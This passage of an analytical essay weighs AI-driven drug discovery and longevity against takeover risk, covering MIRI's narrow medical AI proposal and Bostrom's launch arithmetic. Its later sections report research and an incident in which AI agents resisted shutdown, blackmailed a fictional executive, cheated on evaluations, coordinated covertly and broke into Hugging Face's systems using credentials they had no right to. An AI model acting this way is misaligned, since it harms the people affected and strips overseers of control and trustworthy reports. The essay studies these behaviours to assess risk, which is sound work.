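The lack of a fixed output is probably the easiest problem to deal with, since a company can choose to look only for small molecules. Good data is harder to get. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that image and music generators were trained on billions of pictures and songs, not just on papers about them. Nobody has an example of a person whose aging has stopped. Some companies now run experiments mainly to produce training data, and robots can do part of the work. But Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit says that laboratory biology, which involves many small decisions based on faint signals, is still hard for robots.

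Checking answers seems hardest, because it takes so long. As a partial substitute, researchers can use "aging clocks", formulas that estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood protein levels. In *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors*, Robinson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested protein clocks on two groups of Europeans. The clocks predicted death about as well as classical lifestyle risk factors, according to the abstract quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Age Acceleration in Various Proteomic Clocks Correlates with Risk of Mortality*.

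That is useful, but an aging clock's ability to predict who will die doesn't show that turning the clock back keeps anyone alive. Gray hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer.

### What specialized AI has produced

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, comes closest to testing AI on aging. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that one of the company's AI programs chose a protein called TNIK as a target, and another designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from the target to a candidate drug in roughly 18 months. The company then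 tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients, which had 71 participants and lasted 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the best dose, 60 milligrams once a day, could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 milliliters. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety, and seven patients dropped out because of liver damage.

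In 2026, Insilico looked for effects on aging in blood samples from the same trial. Of the 71 patients, 42 had agreed to have their blood proteins measured. The company ran the results through six aging clocks from independent groups, and all six estimated that the treated patients were biologically younger than those on placebo. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the largest effect came at week four in patients taking 30 milligrams twice a day, whom some clocks estimated to be 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

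The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the drug slowed aging or only treated the lungs. The disease causes inflammation that shows up in blood proteins, so a drug that helped only the lungs could change the clocks' readings too. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, finds the agreement among the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect. But agreement does little to resolve this doubt, since lung inflammation could bias all six clocks in the same direction. The dose with the largest effect on the clocks was not the one with the largest effect on breathing, which may be slightly better evidence that the drug slowed aging, although with so few patients this could easily be chance.

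A larger trial, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, gave its first doses in September 2026. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Only about 25 to 30 percent of drugs get past this stage, according to US government figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Success would show that rentosertib treats a lung disease, but not that it slows aging elsewhere in the body.

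Another AI-assisted drug, Mprosevir, has already reached the market. Chinese regulators conditionally approved it in 2026 for mild to moderate Covid. Its developers used a chemical screen to reduce a library of 49 billion compounds to a little over 100. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that an AI model then narrowed the list to nine within days, and six performed well in the laboratory. Improving the chosen molecule and testing it still took years. Covid drugs are unusually quick to test, so a drug for aging would probably take longer.

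As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that its makers credited to AI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with a decision due in early 2027. It is debatable whether AI "discovered" such drugs. The company that found zasocitinib, for example, relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

The clearest benefit so far is finding drug candidates faster. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's average time to find a candidate as 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If an ordinary project takes 3 years to find a candidate and another 7 for trials, cutting the search to 13 months shortens the project from 10 years to about 8. A larger gain would have to come from drugs that fail less often, and Singh (2026) concludes in *AI in drug discovery* that AI has not yet solved that problem.

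General models like Claude and GPT have had less time to make a difference. In 2026, many people online credited AI with Moderna's cancer vaccine. Its developers used machine learning, but human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A drug that a general model suggested in 2025 would probably still be in early trials or not yet tested in people, so we can't infer much about what these models can do from their lack of finished drugs. AlphaFold and Insilico's programs show that narrow systems can do valuable parts of the work. But people still choose the problem and run the trials, and no narrow system has come close to working out how to stop aging.

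### MIRI's proposal for a medical AI

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) describes how someone might try to build a much more capable system without making it dangerous. In its scenario, one international project does all the world's advanced AI research, everyone else is banned from doing it, and the project has as much time as it needs.

The project would start with a weak AI that reads medical papers and translates the facts in them into a special-purpose language. Suppose a team in Boston reports that it was surprised to find that a certain dose of a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 mice. The translation would record that the dose lowered blood pressure in 40 mice, and leave out Boston and the surprise. Developers would then train a new AI on these facts alone. It would learn medicine without reading about human psychology, the wider world or how to reprogram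 itself. They would make it gradually more capable and stop at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks that cures for cancer and many age-related disorders might come before they had to stop.

The translation matters because ordinary papers mention the outside world and reveal much about how their authors think. MIRI guesses that an AI becomes dangerous sooner if it learns programming, AI research, human psychology, or the theory of conflicts and of its own goals. An AI that can program could help build a stronger one, and an AI that can predict individual people could manipulate them. Knowing which enzymes repair DNA would help it much less with either. Current language models learn all these subjects together, partly because learning to predict text involves learning to predict the people who wrote it.

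Stopping at the first warning sign would also break with current practice. According to MIRI, developers who find troubling behavior usually try one fix after another until it disappears, without learning what caused it. If each fix had a 20 percent chance of removing the cause, a 30 percent chance of only hiding the behavior, and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing, developers who kept going until the behavior disappeared would end up with a hidden problem 60 percent of the time. A project that stopped instead would avoid this, but it might have to stop before it had cured anything, since Claude 3 Opus, a general model from 2024, already routinely showed the signs MIRI has in mind.

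MIRI suggests that an AI trained only on medicine could come to understand much more than medicine as it became more capable. It describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world". For example, an AI trying to explain gaps in trial data might work out that patients sometimes drop out, then that they make choices, and eventually that somebody is running the trial. Some medical problems are also easier to solve with general intelligence, so continuing to improve a system at medicine would eventually make it smarter at everything else.

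The proposal also gives up language models' head start in understanding words like "consent" and "harm". If the persona explanation of emergent misalignment is right, an AI that had never read about people would at least have no fictional villains to imitate, but it would have no decent doctors to imitate either. People would therefore have to rely on its weakness rather than its values for safety.

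MIRI recommends against trying. It thinks most versions of the project would kill everyone if they produced AI at or above the human level, and that a very careful version might be "merely extremely dangerous". It would trust only a handful of people to run that version, because it considers most AI researchers far too optimistic. It also doesn't think governments should take its word for who those people are, so it would rather shut down the research altogether.

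Someone with more faith in AI researchers could accept the design but reject this conclusion. They would still need the ban on everyone else, because halting one project at the first warning sign would not prevent a rival from training a general superintelligence.

### How far a medical AI could go

Ngo hopes that the first AI able to find a cure will be much worse at takeover than at science. This is more optimistic than MIRI's view, since he doesn't propose to keep the AI ignorant of the world. In the earlier example, a system's takeover ability was half its scientific ability, and a takeover required a takeover ability of 8, so the danger began at a scientific ability of 16. If training on medical facts alone reduced the fraction from 0.5 to 0.3, the danger would begin at a scientific ability of about 27.

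MIRI's warning implies that the fraction would not stay at 0.3. Suppose it is 0.3 at a scientific ability of 10 and rises by 0.02 with each additional point. Takeover ability then reaches 8 at a scientific ability of about 17.7, so most of the extra safety is gone. A cure that needs an ability of 10 is still on the safe side, but not one that needs 18.

A lot therefore depends on how much intelligence a cure needs. If Javorsky is right that data and trials hold medicine back more than intelligence does, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over a moderately capable medical AI with better data. People usually use her argument to question AI companies' promises, but it is also a good reason to prefer narrow AI. If a cure instead depends on ideas that only a far more intelligent system could have, developers might reach the danger point before they find a cure.

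Making an AI worse at taking over also doesn't address Nielsen's worry about harmful users. Bostrom warns that specialized AI could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons. A medical AI that knew nothing about human psychology could still help a harmful user who understood it well.

### How long people can afford to wait

Limiting AI to medicine may mean waiting longer for a cure, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His 97 percent limit on the acceptable risk came from comparing 40 remaining years with 1,400. More generally, launching is better if the risk x satisfies

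x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and equal quality give the original 97 percent.

A cure from narrow AI would lower m₀, because people would live longer even without superintelligence. The formula then gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

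| Average years left without superintelligence | Limit if life is equally good afterwards | Limit if life is twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| 60 | 96 percent | 98 percent |
| 200 | 86 percent | 93 percent |
| 700 | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 1,400 | 0 | 50 percent |

A drug that gave everyone another 20 years would lower the limit on acceptable risk by only about one percentage point. Under this model, a large gamble on superintelligence remains acceptable unless narrow AI could provide most of the same benefits. Even a complete cure for aging would leave the limit at 50 percent if superintelligence also made life twice as good.

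A partial cure has more effect on when to launch. Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research reduces the risk over time. Without discounting or differences in quality of life, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. If people have 40 years left on average, the best wait is about 9 years, and the risk at launch is still 19 percent. If narrow AI had already given them 200 years, the best wait would be about 24 years, and the risk would be down to 4 percent.

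People might not even need to have the treatment yet. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then mean roughly 5 years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 9.5 years of waiting now.

He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if general AI is still decades away, because new treatments need long trials. Rentosertib's schedule supports this view. In his more detailed models, most safety progress comes soon after general AI becomes available, and later years of life count for less, so even a complete cure lengthens the best wait only moderately. He tentatively advises moving quickly toward general AI and pausing briefly before fully deploying it, although he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

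Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments of this kind by saying that a rushed superintelligence would kill the same dying people it was supposed to save. They can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose launching. If the risk is 99 percent, launching gives people an average of 14 more years instead of 40, so not launching is also better under his simple model. Their disagreement with anyone who would launch early is mostly about how large the risk is and what else could save people.

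Besides narrow AI and ordinary medical research, they recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Suppose preservation gives each person a probability b of eventually returning for another 1,400 years. Waiting then gives an expected 40 + 1,400b years of life, and the acceptable risk falls by b. If b were 0.3, it would fall from 97 percent to about 67 percent. Nobody knows whether b is near that high, and preservation would help only people who had arranged for it.

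In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model includes only people who are alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves other perspectives for later work, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first.

The omission has a large effect on the result. Suppose each person alive today values humanity's future as much as F extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better only if (1 − x) × (1,400 + F) exceeds 40 + F, so x must be below 1,360/(1,400 + F). If F is 0, the limit is 97 percent, as before. If F is 1,400, it is about 49 percent, and if F is 10,000, it is about 12 percent. A person can therefore reject most of the gambles that Bostrom's simple model accepts without caring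 about trillions of distant descendants.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Many people would presumably refuse to accept a large risk of death in exchange for a much longer life. If the treatment came from a narrow medical AI, they could decline it without stopping anyone else from taking it.

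## What AI agents do when given limited tasks

People already give AI agents limited tasks that end within hours or days, such as fixing a program or answering a set of questions. No current agent could take over the world's laboratories, but if instrumental convergence affects real systems, some agents should already be doing smaller things that nobody asked for, because those things help them complete their tasks.

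An agent analyzing the results of a drug trial might use a colleague's password to get onto a faster computer. Bostrom's thesis predicts this sort of behavior, since nobody requested it and it helps with the task. One such case would be weak evidence for the thesis, which covers agents with very different goals. It also predicts that agents sorting invoices or translating novels will take passwords when a faster computer would help them.

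Other explanations are possible. Language models have learned from many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and an agent may be imitating those stories. Its instructions may conflict, or its training may have taught it to get a high score by any means available. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by changing one part of a test at a time.

| Possible reason for the behavior | Change that should mostly stop it |
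|---|---|
| It helps with the task | Make it useless for the task |
| The agent is imitating stories about AI | Remove the details that resemble such a story |
| The instructions conflict | State which instruction comes first |
| The agent expects a higher score | Make clear that it can't raise the score |

If an agent took the password in 30 of 100 runs when the faster computer would help and in 28 of 100 when it wouldn't, the agent would probably be acting out of habit. If the second number were 2, the agent would be much more likely to be taking the password as a means to an end.

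Reward-seeking and instrumental convergence are only partly competing explanations. Passwords, computers and time are also useful to an agent whose final goal is a high score. Evidence that agents seek reward can therefore also be evidence of convergence, if they seek it by gaining access or resources that would help with many other goals.

### Resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. They had AI agents solve simple math problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, as Thorstad describes it, the agent received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted an agent as resisting if it still answered later problems.

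In early tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The researchers later tested 13 models. Several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, and the highest rate was 97 percent.

The main objection is that the agents had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this by telling the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer instructions reduced interference, although some models still sometimes interfered.

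The DeepMind result is good evidence that these models don't value staying on for its own sake. It is less clearly evidence against instrumental convergence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded from Gemini's reasoning that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and staying on to finish a task is what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The result also suggests that adding a sentence to the instructions is an easy remedy, at least for models like these.

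Palisade found that the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. An agent that reasoned carefully about finishing its task would have no obvious reason to behave this way, so quirks of training probably explain some of the resistance.

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. He distinguishes this from the claims that, without substantial intervention, future systems will probably resist too, and that they will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He adds that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, which seems fair. An agent might also resist shutdown to finish a few math problems but not when resisting would disempower humanity.

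### Harmful acts when goals conflict

In the math problems, the agent had no one to harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would harm someone to protect their position or their goal. They gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional business's email and a harmless goal, such as advancing the business's interests. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the AI that afternoon.

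Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. So the blackmail depended on a threat to the AI or its goal, as we would expect if it was a means to an end. Direct instructions not to behave this way made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

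However, the scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and hardly any other way out, so a model trained on fiction might predict that the AI in the story will use the secret. The researchers acknowledged that the setup was artificial. As a partial check, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

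That is the opposite of what we would expect if the model misbehaved only when it thought nothing was at stake. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to treat the story as real in some runs may also have led it to play its role more fully. Later training can make such misconduct much rarer, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Convergent subgoals during training

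If reinforcement learning makes models more focused on results, it might make them more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests this on one fairly small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. At each stage, the researchers gave it the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, and another AI judged whether the model's answers contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown, running copies of itself or hacking computers.

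After the model had learned from written examples, its answers contained such reasoning on 19 of the 76 tasks, or 25 percent. Training on preferences between answers raised this to 38 percent. The model then began reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The rate reached 46 percent early in this stage but fell to 12 percent, or 9 tasks, by the end. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 36 percent before reinforcement learning to 22 percent after it.

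More training of this kind did not steadily increase talk of power, which counts somewhat against Byrnes' expectation that rewarding results makes a system ruthless. The evidence is limited, partly because the two AI judges agreed on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (usually short words or parts of words). This could account for some of the decline, because a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of space before mentioning any plan.

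A more basic limitation is that the benchmark measures what a model writes about a described situation. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* acknowledges that such an answer doesn't show that the model has a matching goal or would behave the same way elsewhere. Three features of a task's wording explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores: whether it used openly harmful language, mentioned a good cause or described people as obstacles.

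Direct instructions have a much larger effect. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Jakub Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The model showed convergent behavior in 82 percent of its answers when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in only 3 percent when the addition discouraged it. The 82 percent is not the model's default rate, since the prompt asked for the behavior, but 3 percent is low. The same responsiveness would also help a user who wanted the model to seek power, which is the danger that worries Nielsen.

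Wording also affects how often agents cheat on tests. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, from June 2025, describes four scenarios in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic could exploit flaws in the scoring. Small changes to the prompt had large effects on how often they did, which makes it hard to say how strongly any model is inclined to use forbidden means.

### The Hugging Face incident

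In July 2026, OpenAI agents given a limited task broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

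OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in one program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove success. The task was limited in nearly every way, with a single target, a fixed budget and a pass-or-fail result. But the people who designed the test estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

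OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they got into private records and code.

They mostly did so to find out how the test worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But a published paper about the test had led them to believe that a second check would examine the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find information about this check in Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI classified these motives,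 and the investigators didn't have time to review its work carefully.

The investigators understand that OpenAI wasn't using the second check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Like the broomstick that keeps adding water to a full cauldron, they kept working because they weren't certain they had succeeded.

For many of these agents, ordinary work had no chance of success, so the limits on their goal gave little protection. Suppose an agent believed that handing in its flag had a 20 percent chance of passing, and that learning about the scoring would raise this to 40 percent. If it cared only about passing, it would break into Hugging Face, however small its task was. It wouldn't need to want to harm the company, because its goal gave no weight to the company's security.

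Reward-seeking explains the attack much better than conflicting instructions or imitation of fiction. Conflicting instructions are a poor explanation because the agents' instructions made clear that only the specified weakness counted, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One of them concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Imitation of fiction also seems less likely than in the blackmail experiment, because nobody had written a plot for the agents to follow.

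The means the agents used look a lot like those on Bostrom's list. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared computing resources or login details, and others worked on getting better internet access for the whole group. But the 700 agents are far from 700 independent pieces of evidence, because about 95 percent of those involved were copies of a single research model, they copied ideas from one another, and they were all doing the same kind of task. The task also required hacking, so it is less surprising that they thought of hacking something else than if they had been designing a drug.

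Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make their tasks impossible, because the results would help other agents cheat. Many of them had little of their budget left or believed they had already spoiled their own chances. This behavior fits Bostrom's account, in which staying in operation matters only as far as it serves the final goal, better than it fits a fixed survival instinct. It fits less well with the idea that each agent sought only its own score, since the sacrifices mostly benefited others. According to one OpenAI researcher, the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they treated the group's success as a goal.

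The agents' scruples had some effect. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because this would manipulate a person, and the agent that suggested the plan dropped it. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using login details it had no right to. Yet of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

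In the takeover example, a weak dislike of seizing control was enough to prevent it, because ordinary research was almost as likely to succeed. The incident is more like the case where ordinary research is hopeless, and the agents' scruples were mostly too weak to restrain them. A medical AI could face the same situation if its developers set a trial target that no available drug could reach.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. They also didn't investigate how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

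### How much cheating varies between models

OpenAI's agents weren't the only ones to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve its task's goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of AI capabilities. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8 percent.

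Newer figures vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents exploit weaknesses in the scoring without completing the intended task, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent.

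These are all capable language models, and some of the strongest cheat the least, so a model can be good at tasks without cheating often. Developers' training choices probably explain a good part of the difference in rates, which suggests that other developers could reduce their models' rates too. But Gray Swan didn't test this by training the same model in different ways, and some models may cheat less because they can do more of the tasks honestly.

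Cheating rates are higher on a second benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 percent probability of cheating, the next best model 39 percent, and Grok 78 percent. Opus 5.5 does well on both tests, but its rate on CheatBench is nearly three times its rate on the other. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. He also warns that training may teach models to avoid the monitors that look for cheating, in which case some of the improvement would come from models hiding it better.

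Even a 0.8 percent rate of cheating is high for an agent that works all day. If it has 100 independent opportunities to cheat, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, partly because a habit of cheating may be a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. The experiments on emergent misalignment give this some support, since models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive in general, though not broadly malicious.

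### Safe because unwilling or because unable

None of these agents could have taken control from humanity, so it matters why they have done so little damage. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

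Their reason matters a great deal for a system able to cure aging. Suppose two systems each have a slightly wrong goal, with a 90 percent chance that more power would help to achieve it. The first has a 1 percent chance of being able to get that power and a 40 percent chance of being willing to use it. The second has a 40 percent chance of being able and a 1 percent chance of being willing. Both have a 0.36 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so they look equally safe today. If developers make both systems more capable, until each has a 90 percent chance of being able to get that power, the first system's risk rises to about 32 percent and the second's to 0.8 percent.

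The experiments mainly measured willingness, but in situations where agents had little to gain, such as blackmailing a fictional executive or passing a test, rather than in choices about the future of humanity. An agent that cheats on a test might still care enough about people not to disempower them, and one that behaves well in 25 scenarios might never have had an opportunity large enough to tempt it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up.

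Greater ability could also reduce the temptation. Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis by legitimate work, and a system that could find a cure through ordinary research would likewise have less reason to look for another way. But it would still have to wait for trials, so even a very capable system might find the permitted route slow and uncertain.

Developers could test for this directly. They could give a medical agent a target it could not honestly reach by the deadline, leave it able to access laboratory accounts it was not authorized to use, and vary whether those accounts would help. If the agent reported failure and left the accounts alone across many different medical tasks, that would be much better evidence than a low average rate of cheating. But the test would only cover an agent that people could switch off, and an agent that cooperated only because that was useful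 under those conditions might also pass.
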